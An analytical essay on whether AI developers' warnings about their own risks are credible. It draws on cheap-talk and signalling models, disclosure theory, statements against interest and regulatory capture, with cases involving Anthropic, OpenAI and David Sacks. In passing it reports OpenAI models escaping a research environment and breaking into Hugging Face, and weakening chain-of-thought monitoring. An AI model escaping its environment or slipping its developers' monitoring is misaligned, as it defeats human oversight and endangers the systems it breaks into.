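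Lifland would test this directly. He favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating hard for an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have development resume, as slowly as possible without losing. The pause could be reversed, so the only loss would be the time spent waiting for an answer. Anthropic's choices in November, which included delaying a training run by six weeks, were far smaller steps.

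Some forms of "slowing down" don't require a company to give up its lead. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* uses the term to include shifting effort away from work that leads more directly to dangerous outcomes, as well as reducing the general speed of progress. A company could do some of this by itself, and rivals would have less to gain from its restraint.

The two-company model gives some support to leading by example if the companies meet more than once. Suppose they play the original prisoner's dilemma with every new generation of models. Each slows down until the other races, then races in every later round. A company that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, while a company that keeps cooperating gets 3 every round. If *w* is the weight a company gives to each round relative to the one before, cooperating is better when 3/(1 − *w*) is greater than 4 + *w*/(1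 − *w*), which simplifies to *w* being greater than one third. Companies that care even moderately about the future could therefore restrain each other without any law.

Recursive self-improvement threatens that arrangement. If a company believes one more generation of models would put it permanently ahead, it expects no later round in which its rival could retaliate, so *w* falls towards zero.

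## When a company's statement about its own risks should be believed

The two-company model shows that a developer can sincerely ask for a law against its own conduct, but one that cared only about its market position could make the same request in the same words. Outsiders therefore need some way to judge whether to believe such statements. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, and courts for much longer.

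### Sincerity, truth and trust

People who argue about the companies' warnings tend to mix up three questions that can have different answers: whether the speaker believes the warning, whether it is true, and whether it is a reason to trust the speaker with the technology.

Suppose a man leaving a party says, sincerely and correctly, that he is too drunk to drive. His friends have good reason to trust his word, but not to give him the car keys. Now suppose a salesman tells every household on a street that its wiring is dangerous so that he can sell them rewiring. He hasn't inspected any of it, but the wiring in one house really is about to catch fire. That family would be unwise to ignore him just because he earns a commission.

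In his September essay, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring, its main way of checking its models. If he believes this and it is true, people should take his next report more seriously, but they should also be less willing to let OpenAI train much stronger models while it depends on that method. Neither praise for his honesty nor cynicism about his motives addresses that concern.

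Sincerity is also weaker evidence of truth than it seems. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone above ten per cent, he presumably meant it. But people who fear AI are unusually likely to take jobs in AI safety, so a safety team's level of worry partly reflects who applied. People who think the danger is unmanageable tend to refuse such jobs or resign, which has the opposite effect. An insider's sincere opinion is most useful when it rests on something outsiders have not seen, such as test results or failed methods. Pachocki's technical account of why monitoring is getting worse is therefore probably more useful than a probability estimate would have been.

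Sincere and strategic motives can coexist. A chief executive may believe that AI is dangerous and also notice that saying so attracts good researchers. His belief explains why he does not say the opposite, while the advantage may explain his timing, his choice of audience and what he leaves out. If he would have said the same thing without believing it, the statement is not evidence that he believes it, even if he does.

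Sincerity is harder to define for a company because thousands of people work there and disagree. Below, a company is "sincere" if its leaders would act on the stated belief even when doing so was expensive, and "strategic" if they would not.

### What cheap talk can convey

Cheap talk is a message that carries no direct expense or penalty for the sender and that nobody can check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that if the sender's and receiver's interests overlap enough, the sender can still reveal roughly, though not exactly, where the truth lies.

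Their best-known example adapts easily to AI. Suppose the true level of risk is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. Only the company knows the number. The public chooses a response and wants it to match the risk. The company wants the response to be higher than that by a fixed amount *b*, perhaps because strict rules would hurt its smaller rivals more. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wanted.

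Honest reporting of the exact number breaks down quickly. Suppose the company wants the public to believe the risk is higher than it really is by an amount *b*, and let *b* be 0.1. If the public took the company's figures at face value, a company that knew the risk was 0.5 would report 0.6. The public would learn to subtract 0.1, the company would start adding 0.2, and eventually the figures would mean nothing.

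A cruder code can survive. The company says "low" if the risk is below some cut-off *c* and "high" if it is above. On hearing "low", the public assumes the middle of the lower range, *c*/2. On hearing "high", it assumes (1 + *c*)/2. The company will keep to the code only if it is indifferent between the two words when the risk is exactly at the cut-off. The response it wants there is *c* + *b*, so this has to lie halfway between the public's two responses:

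*c* + *b* = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], which gives *c* = ½ − 2*b*.

If *b* is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3 and the public responds with 0.15 or 0.65. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives the same figures. No code with three or more words would last at this level of bias. If *b* is 0.25 or more, the cut-off is zero or below, so the company would always say "high" and the public would learn nothing.

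Two words still cut the public's average squared error by 63 per cent, from 0.083 with no words to 0.031. So a warning can be useful even if it is easy to give. How useful it is depends on how far the company's interests are from the public's, and AI executives share at least some interest with the public because they would die in the same catastrophe.

However, a company with a reason to exaggerate its risks tells the public more when it says "low" than when it says "high", because "low" places the risk between 0 and 0.3, while "high" could mean anything from 0.3 to 1. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) says it seems natural that a sender with an upward bias can credibly "confess" that the true value is the lowest possible.

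If a company instead wants the public to think the risk is lower than it is, the cut-off moves to 0.7, and "high" means that the risk is in the top 30 per cent. The same warning can therefore be vague or very alarming, depending on whether the company wants to overstate or understate the risk. People who disagree about the companies' warnings may actually disagree about which of these the companies want. That may also vary with the audience, since a company could want legislators to worry about AI in general and customers to feel relaxed about its own product.

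In this model, it is pointless to analyse the difference between an executive who says 15 per cent and one who says 25. Real speakers are probably somewhat more honest. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and facts that the sender can withhold but not falsify at the other. A sender who dislikes lying, or fears getting caught, falls in between.

A company can be more credible when it compares risks than when it says how large each one is. Wolitzky describes a model in which a seller has two products, a buyer wants at most one, and the seller gains equally from selling either. The seller can credibly say which product is better, because he has no reason to lie about that, and saying so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Calling both products wonderful would not help him. Likewise, a company that wanted to sound alarmed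 about everything could still be believed about which danger was greatest, as long as it had no stake in the order. That is more likely to be true when it ranks technical problems than when it ranks itself against rivals or foreign governments.

### What makes a signal costly

If words are weak evidence, a listener can look at what companies give up. In the job market, anyone can claim to be productive. Spence (1973) showed in *Job Market Signaling* that employers could still identify productive workers by their education, even if it taught them nothing, provided that productive workers found it easier than others did.

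In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level of education and 1 to everyone else. If the required level is 1.5, a less productive worker would net 0.5 (2 − 1.5) by studying, so they take the wage of 1 instead. A more productive worker nets 1.25 (2 − 0.75), so they study. Any required level between 1 and 2 separates the two groups. Below 1, everyone studies and the employer can't tell the groups apart.

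In Spence's model, a signal works because it costs more for people who lack the quality in question, not simply because it is expensive. A company that delays a model by six weeks, as Anthropic did in November, loses about the same revenue whether or not it is sincere. The delay can still help to distinguish sincere companies from insincere ones, because a sincere company believes it is buying some safety with the money, and this reduces the net cost. Spence's definition of cost allows for this, since it includes psychic costs as well as financial ones.

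But an insincere company will also delay if a short delay earns it enough admiration, just as everyone studies when the requirement is too low. A gesture is good evidence of sincerity only if it is expensive relative to the praise it brings, so a public that is easily impressed will find it harder to tell which companies are sincere.

Spence's model also separates what an act reveals from how much good it does. If half the workers are of each type and nobody studies, everyone earns 1.5. With the education requirement at 1.5, the less productive earn 1 and the more productive keep 1.25 after the cost of studying, so education reveals who is more productive but leaves everyone worse off. Similarly, an AI company could prove its sincerity with a sacrifice that did nothing for safety. Fixing a serious security hole that any competent company would have fixed, on the other hand, would help the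 public a lot but reveal almost nothing about the company's motives.

Spence wrote about job-seekers, who enter the market too seldom to build a reputation for honest signalling. He noted that reputation can make more prominent participants' signals credible, as signalling costs do for job-seekers. His own essay was an example. Readers who expected him to keep publishing could suppose that he had a reason to describe its contents accurately.

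AI companies publish constantly, so they have a reputation to lose. But this only gives them a reason to be honest if someone eventually finds out when they aren't. Outsiders may learn within months that a company misreported a test, but they may not know for years whether its forecast of catastrophe was right. A company also has less reason to protect its reputation if it expects its next model to put it permanently ahead, just as it has less reason to keep to a mutual slowdown.

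Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It defined costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender if it backs down. This definition is broader than Spence's, since a promise alone can qualify if breaking it would harm the sender. Much of the earlier work is about international conflict, where failing to send credible signals can end in war, according to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*.

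CSET distinguished four mechanisms:

- *Tying hands* means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- *Sunk costs* are costs that the sender accepts from the start, such as building a large testing facility.
- *Installment costs* fall due later, such as those of continuing to account for how data centres use their chips.
- *Reducible costs* come up front, but the sender can recover them over time. CSET's examples include investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

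Reducible costs are probably the weakest evidence of sincerity, because a company might make the investment for the return. Installment costs seem to be stronger evidence, since the company has to keep bearing them after the publicity fades. In a case study on language models, CSET credited Anthropic with incurring installment costs by holding back Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product.

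A public commitment can also bind a company very little. OpenAI's promise to withhold scaling "as needed" is so vague that the company would lose little by breaking it. CSET also warned that observers can misread signals, and that companies and governments may think differently about what they stand to lose.

### When silence is suspicious

Some facts about risk can be checked, such as how often a model's safeguards fail a standard test. A company may be able to hide such a result but not falsify it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, independently found that in this situation, an audience that assumes the worst about withheld information can get everyone to disclose it.

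Suppose five developers' safeguards fail 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of the time. Customers know these five figures but not which belongs to whom. If nobody publishes, customers assume the average, 30 per cent, for each developer. The two best developers would rather publish their figures. Once they do, the average among the rest is 40 per cent, so the developer at 30 publishes too. That leaves an average of 45, so the developer at 40 publishes. By the end of this process, which economists call unravelling, only the worst developer hasn't published, and customers can infer its figure.

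The developer at 40 per cent published a bad result because customers would otherwise have assumed an even worse one, so publishing it did not require unusual candour. Companies may volunteer unflattering facts because their audience has learned to distrust silence. The public benefits whatever the motive, but it should be careful about judging a company's character from such disclosures.

Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) state two conditions for the result. The first is that the sender always has the information and the audience knows this. The second is that disclosure has no drawbacks for the sender. Neither holds very well for frontier AI. Nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, so a company that gives no figure may have no reliable one to give. Where a test does exist, a company that fears what it would show can decline to run it and then truthfully say it has no results.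 Disclosure also has drawbacks, because details of a weakness can help attackers, competitors and people suing the company.

The audience also has to be sceptical enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple game in which a sender held private information and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

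That result is discouraging for AI because the public gets little feedback. A shopper who buys a bad product soon finds out, but most people will never learn what was in a test report that a developer withheld. Regulators could help by requiring every developer to run the same tests and publicly confirm that it has done so. A developer that didn't publish its results would then find it much harder to give an innocent explanation.

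### Statements against interest

Courts usually do not accept a second-hand statement as proof of what it asserts, because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. US federal courts make an exception when that person is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to their own financial or legal interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. People lie to help themselves much more often than to harm themselves, which is a reason to think the speaker was sincere. The speaker may still be mistaken, since someone can honestly confess to a debt they do not owe.

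In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court limited the exception. Police had found cocaine in a man's car, and he admitted carrying it but said it was for Williamson. The Court held that the exception covers only the remarks that incriminate the speaker, not the rest of the confession, because a liar can make a false story more persuasive by mixing in some damaging truth.

Readers of executives' essays could adopt the same rule. Amodei's remark that Anthropic has "made many mistakes" makes his defence of its strategy sound more balanced, but it isn't evidence for that defence. The admission is also very mild, since nearly every company has made mistakes.

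Pachocki's statement that "no lab" has solved alignment well enough doesn't go much against OpenAI's interest either, since it gives customers no reason to switch to a competitor. His account of monitoring goes against that interest more, because regulators and hostile lawyers can quote specifics from it. But the same essay asks for mandatory safety bars for everyone, and a frank account of OpenAI's difficulties makes that request more persuasive.

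Admitting a risk can harm some of a company's interests and serve others. It might worry customers but please recruits and legislators. Describing a risk to investors also gives a listed company more legal protection if they later accuse it of hiding that risk. In the 2023 debate over publishing probabilities, some people argued that chief executives' alarming figures did their firms no harm. If so, the figures were not against the companies' interest and are weaker evidence of sincerity.

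Policymakers therefore face a trade-off. Protecting companies from lawsuits when they admit to risks would probably lead to more admissions, but each would prove less about the company that made it.

### How much a statement should change someone's mind

Imagine 100 sincere companies and 100 strategic ones, and suppose that 90 of the sincere companies and 60 of the strategic ones publicly say that their own work is dangerous. A listener who picks a company at random starts with a 50 per cent chance that it is sincere. Of the 150 companies that make the statement, 90 are sincere, so hearing it should raise that probability only to 60 per cent.

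If half of the sincere companies but only a tenth of the strategic ones take some expensive action, then 45 sincere and 6 strategic companies will both make the statement and take the action. The probability that a company that does both is sincere is 45 out of 51, or 88 per cent. Most of the increase comes from the action, which by itself would have raised the probability from 50 to 83 per cent.

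| What the listener observes | Sincere companies | Strategic companies | Probability of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| The statement | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| The statement and the act | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| The statement but not the act | 45 | 54 | 45% |
| No statement | 10 | 40 | 20% |

A company that makes the statement and then fails to act seems slightly less likely to be sincere than it did before. Because most companies make such statements, whether sincere or not, silence is stronger evidence than a statement. These percentages are invented, but the method is useful because critics and admirers must estimate how often an insincere company would have done the same thing.

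The calculation assumes, perhaps too generously, that strategic companies that make the statement are no more likely to act than other strategic companies. A company working hard on its image might both make the statement and act. If 20 of the 60 strategic companies that made the statement also acted, the probability would be 69 per cent instead of 88.

Repeating the statement adds very little evidence, because a company that has decided to warn the public, for whatever reason, will usually keep doing so. If all 150 companies repeat themselves, 90 of them are still sincere and the probability that a given company is sincere is still 60 per cent. If 95 per cent of the sincere companies and 90 per cent of the strategic ones repeat the statement, the probability rises only to 61 per cent. Counting ten speeches as ten separate pieces of evidence would wrongly push it above 98 per cent. A repeated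 warning is more informative if circumstances have changed, for example if the company has lost a large contract over the warning and still repeats it.

Agreement among companies can also be weak evidence. Altman endorsed Amodei's call to slow down within hours of its release, when it had become easier to say such a thing and staying silent might have looked bad. A warning from Zuckerberg, who had complained about other labs' gloom, would have been more surprising and therefore better evidence.

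The percentages can also change as companies learn what works. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics (2023)* raises this problem for companies that want to signal good conduct. It considers how easily a company could send the signal without doing what it stands for, how context affects the signal's meaning, and how perverse incentives change that meaning. Suppose that warning the public turns out to be good for business, and the number of strategic companies that do it rises from 60 to 90, the same as the number of sincere ones. A warning then leaves the listener exactly 50 per cent confident that the company is sincere, so it no longer helps to distinguish sincere companies from strategic ones, even though the sincere companies have not changed.

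### Claims that outsiders can check

Judging a company's sincerity is difficult, and for many purposes it may be unnecessary. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, April 2020) proposed that developers make more claims that others could check. Its 59 authors included Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI and later at Anthropic. The paper defined a verifiable claim as a statement that could turn out to be false and whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and argument, even if they cannot be certain.

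"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" responded to the many ethics principles that companies had published, which were not binding and which outsiders could not easily compare with the companies' behaviour. It pointed out that airline passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that surround flying, not because of its publicity about safety. Passengers therefore do not have to judge whether the manufacturer's chief executive is sincere.

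"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" makes ten recommendations covering institutions, software and hardware. They include outside auditors, rewards for people who find safety flaws, and records detailed enough for someone to reconstruct how a developer built a system. Another is that a lab measure precisely how much computing power a single project used. One of the paper's motivating questions was whether a developer could verify that its competitors would follow best practice instead of cutting corners. Companies say they need that assurance before slowing down.

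OpenAI's promise to withhold scaling "as needed" could be made verifiable. For example, OpenAI could promise not to train a model with more than a stated amount of computing power until a named outside assessor has confirmed that its monitoring catches a stated share of planted misbehaviour. People could still argue about whether the numbers were strict enough, but they could check whether OpenAI had kept its word without knowing why it made the promise.

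Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified. Amodei's claim that powerful AI can be built safely is a good example. An auditor can check that Anthropic ran a test, but cannot yet check whether its methods will work on systems that do not exist. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledged that verification would not be enough unless governments and other bodies aligned developers' incentives with the public interest.

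A shorter follow-up, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), described the aim as an environment in which developers can earn trust "if they are trustworthy". The condition matters because a good checking system should also make people trust some companies less. The paper noted that trust in people and institutions depends on motives and integrity as well as competence, but said that its mechanisms mostly could not address motives. An audit might therefore show that a company had behaved well for years without showing how it would behave once nobody could stop it.

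By 2026, developers were publishing far more about their models than they had in 2020. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes the 244-page system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) that Anthropic published on 7 April for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had decided the model was too good at hacking for a general release, and gave access only to selected technology partners. Those partners could test some of the card's claims, but most readers had to take Anthropic's word for much of it, despite the unusual detail.

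The embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September come closer to what the 2020 paper recommended, because they can examine information a company has not published. Avin and colleagues argue that auditing builds trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has meaningful consequences. A company that invites evaluators in can help meet the first condition by letting them publish their findings. It can do little about the second, because it can waive any penalty it imposes on itself.

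## Whether the warnings are marketing or a bid for favourable rules

Many people who hear an AI executive warn about AI suspect a commercial motive. Some think the executive is promoting the product, because calling it dangerous makes it sound powerful. Others think the executive wants rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. These motives would lead to different behaviour, so it helps to test them separately. Even if every warning were sincere, people could still object that nobody chose these companies to decide how fast AI should develop.

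### Danger as advertising

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology in society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its technology but presents them as something to fear. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the word with the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling investors on a "mind-control ray". Doctorow means the overblown claim that Meta's technology is amazingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Facebook controls minds is repeating that claim as a warning.

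Vinsel was complaining about critics, but the idea extends easily to a company that frightens people about its own product. Vice applied it to AI, remarking that people say such technologies could ruin us all "when they're selling something".

In April 2026, after his competitor Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, Altman told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that the restriction was "clearly incredible marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes him comparing Anthropic to somebody who builds a bomb and then announces, "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million".

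Altman had an obvious interest in saying so, and within four months his own company was making similar statements. In August OpenAI said that its unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own safety framework (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). In July other OpenAI models had already escaped from a research environment and broken into Hugging Face, which is hard to explain as publicity, even if a cynic could say that OpenAI's August statement copied a good advertisement. AI models had become good at hacking, so Anthropic's warning was accurate in substance, although we can't infer Anthropic's motive from that.

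Some analysts read Anthropic's June post about a possible pause as a pitch to investors. Rob Enderle, of the consultancy Enderle Group, accepted that the productivity gains in the post were probably real. But he said in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) that Anthropic was "hyping its capabilities" and suggesting that managing its technology safely required huge, continuing funding. Anthropic had just raised $65 billion, and it filed its first paperwork for a stock market listing that week.

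The timing of Anthropic's warnings looks bad but proves little. The company was raising money or preparing to sell shares for most of 2026, and it or Amodei issued a major statement about risk in January, June, September and November, so some of those statements were bound to fall close to a financing.

The content of the warnings is better evidence. If they were mainly advertising, they should dwell on dangers that make the product sound powerful, such as a model taking over the world, more than on everyday failures, such as getting a customer's refund wrong. To some extent they do. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that Anthropic has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about ordinary chatbot errors, and that it used a "veneer of safety" to market itself.

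But Amodei also reported in September that Anthropic had experienced milder versions of the Hugging Face incident. If a business wants software that follows instructions, this news gives it no reason to buy from Anthropic. Amodei's concern also predates the company's products, since he co-wrote a paper on AI safety problems in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed.

Some of the warnings are literally marketing, because Anthropic paid to broadcast them. Its television advertisement "There's hope in hard questions" showed a burning house, then facial recognition, a person sleeping in the street and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether people can trust AI. Altman said he had thought it was satire.

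If the warnings are marketing, investors and recruits are more likely targets than television viewers. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* argues that describing AI as immensely powerful supports the idea that only a few companies can build it safely, which helps them raise money. The State of AI, a trade newsletter, calls existential risk an "unusually cheap" subject for Anthropic because it sets the company apart from competitors. However, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* called extinction "a doozy of a risk factor", and it is an odd thing to tell shareholders about.

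A reputation for safety does help Anthropic recruit. Amodei himself writes that many people joined because of some responsible practice, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September, had joined for the company's safety reputation. The State of AI reports that Coxon described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. He had little reason to flatter an employer he had just left in protest, so his account counts against the idea that the safety talk is only for show.

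### Whether warnings drive customers away

A company that cared only about sales would keep quiet if its warnings repelled buyers. Airlines learned long ago to keep quiet about danger, according to *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026). By the 1930s their advertisements avoided mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work, because these might make people think of a crash. During a wave of hijackings and bomb threats in the 1980s, Pan Am broke the taboo by insisting it was safe. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie and killed 270 people. The aviation security expert Glen Winn says this finally persuaded the industry to stop using the word "safe".

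Gioino thinks Amodei is repeating Pan Am's mistake. Engineers, corporate buyers and investors take his warnings as a sign of diligence, but the general public hears that every AI company, including his, is bringing on a dystopia.

The comparison is imperfect because a nervous passenger can avoid a plane crash by taking the train, but a customer who cancels a Claude subscription is just as exposed to an AI catastrophe as before. Fear should therefore hurt AI sales less than airline sales. Anthropic's sales are consistent with this. Kahn reports that by August the company was earning at an annual rate of $65 billion, more than seven times its rate at the end of 2025, thanks partly to its coding tools. It might have sold more without the warnings, but there is no sign that they drove many customers away.

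The damage is clearer in politics, since frightened people can still vote. Several AI chief executives privately told Axios that they feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* cites a CNBC count of 48 data centre projects, worth over $150 billion, that were blocked or delayed in 2025. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The cloud computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that investors should have expected the government to take an interest in "something powerful enough to scare people".

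Whether warnings caused any of this is much less clear. The investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI and asked him to be more positive. Amodei replied on X that the main cause was "a crisis of trust", and that the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet fulfilled their big promises, such as curing cancer. His June essay treats hostility to data centres mostly as an expression of wider economic worries.

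Amodei's answer weakens one argument for his own sincerity. If his warnings have done little to turn people against AI, they have done Anthropic little harm, and an insincere executive could have given them too. If Baker is right that they have done serious harm, it is harder to see why someone who only wanted sales would keep giving them, so his attack makes Amodei look more sincere than Amodei's own defence does.

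### Who gains from regulation

Regulatory capture means regulation shaped to serve the firms it is meant to control. The economist George Stigler made the classic case for the idea in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries often seek out regulation and that it usually benefits them. Established firms organise to get rules that keep new competitors out because such a rule may be worth millions to each firm, while each customer loses too little to bother fighting it.

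Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, added a refinement in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had the support of Baptists, who wanted less drinking, and of bootleggers, who wanted the legal shops closed so that they could sell more. Politicians could quote the Baptists in public while the bootleggers made money.

Critics of AI companies suspect that the same people are both the Baptists and the bootleggers, which makes their motives harder to separate. But in Yandle's example, the bootleggers' profits are no evidence that the Baptists are wrong about alcohol. Similarly, a rule can enrich an AI company and still protect the public.

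David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, is the best-known proponent of the capture theory. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark of Anthropic called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", though his venture capital firm had invested in it (Fortune, 2025).

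By March 2026 Sacks was less sure about Anthropic's motive. The campaign site MRC Free Speech America (2026) quoted his objection to a "permissioning regime", in which companies would need Washington's approval to release models or sell AI chips abroad. He accepted that Anthropic might want this for ideological reasons rather than to shut out competitors. Without the claim about motive, his charge is a prediction about what the rules would do.

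Sacks restated that prediction on 30 November, in response to Amodei's outline for a law. VandeHei and Allen quote him saying that the proposals involve "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If a law required a $5 million audit, for example, it would cost 0.05 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 25 per cent for one that earns $20 million.

Suppose also that both companies keep a fifth of their revenue as profit. The small one goes from a profit of $4 million to a loss of $1 million and may have to close. The large one's profit falls from $2 billion to $1.995 billion. To earn back the $5 million, it needs $25 million in extra sales, which it could get by taking all the customers of one such rival and a quarter of another's. If it takes more than that, its profit will be higher than it was before the law.

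### Which companies the rules would cover

The large company gets no such advantage if the small one doesn't have to buy the audit. Writing on X in August, Amodei said that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. His main example was SB 53, a California law on safety reporting that Anthropic supported. He said that it exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had objected to the lower threshold in an earlier bill, SB 1047.

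If companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt, the company earning $20 million pays nothing. The $5 million audit then costs any company that has to buy it at most 1 per cent of its revenue. That is still a larger share for a challenger with $600 million in revenue than for Anthropic, but it would rarely decide which of them survives.

A threshold based on computing power can have a very different effect. In October a bill that Anthropic had drafted began circulating in Congress. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), it classed any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) as a frontier system. Sacks said some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that this threshold would eventually catch most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes'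 *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the bill's threshold.

A rough calculation supports Sacks on this point. Suppose a rented AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, which are plausible figures for Nvidia's H100. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost $14 million. Training one with 10²⁷ operations would cost $1.4 billion. The $5 million audit adds about 36 per cent to the cost of the first model and less than 0.5 per cent to the cost of the second. As computing gets cheaper, more small companies will cross a fixed threshold each year.

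Lawmakers could deal with most of this by exempting companies below a certain revenue, or by raising the compute threshold over time. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July, scales its duties to the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). So regulating frontier AI doesn't have to seriously harm startups, and the details of a company's proposals are better evidence of its motives than its general support for regulation.

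Sacks also worries about businesses that customise many small models, and a revenue exemption may not help them. A bank with $10 billion in revenue would far exceed any such limit. If the law required an audit for each model, auditing 40 customised models would cost the bank $200 million, while a lab that sold a single model family might pay only once. The bank's bill would depend largely on whether the law counted only the computing power used to customise a model or also the computing power used to train the original.

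However, a low threshold isn't proof of capture. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A company might want the law to cover those models because it sincerely thinks they are dangerous or because it wants to burden small rivals.

### Two opposite complaints about one bill

Sacks complained that Anthropic's draft bill covered too many companies, while safety advocates thought it was too weak. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the text that Politico published on 16 October. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack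 or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. He thought it read as if Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

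If both complaints are right, the draft closely resembles the kind of regulation Stigler described. It would impose duties on many companies, give the government little power to stop the leading companies, and remove some stricter state laws. This is probably the best evidence of regulatory capture that Anthropic's critics have.

The complaints aren't fully consistent, though. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI pointed out that the draft did not require evaluators to hold a licence, so they would compete to offer the cheapest, least demanding checks. Instead of $5 million, an audit like that might cost $200,000, which is 1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 million. It would protect the public badly, but it wouldn't bankrupt many startups. The draft looks more like a company's attempt to protect itself from a strict regulator than an attempt to shut out small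 competitors.

Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. By the end of November, Amodei was proposing that states be free to go further than the federal law. He did so after a public outcry, so the change is better evidence that criticism works than of what Anthropic originally wanted.

### Freezing the race

A general slowdown could also protect a leading company's position, an objection raised in the Chinese commentary on Pachocki's essay. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, welcomed Anthropic's interest in safety but asked whether the company hoped to freeze everyone's progress so that it could catch up or stay ahead. He told SiliconANGLE that a freeze would help Anthropic keep its lead in sales to businesses.

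Mueller's question is a weak test because Anthropic would look guilty whether it was ahead or behind. A freeze would help a company catch up only if it stopped the leaders alone. In August, Amodei wrote that Anthropic does prefer a version of pacing that would slow the very best models without constraining companies that were catching up, and that this "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs".

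A month later, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The two statements seem to conflict, but they are compatible if the frontier companies keep their positions relative to each other while smaller challengers narrow the gap with all of them. That requires the challengers to be free to catch up, and a law with a low compute threshold would slow them down too.

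Capture also poorly explains the industry as a whole. If strict rules favoured every large developer, all of them should want such rules. But Amodei wrote in August that six months earlier most of the industry had still been trying to stop states from regulating AI. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* describes a similar disagreement over a bill that would require independent evaluations every four months.

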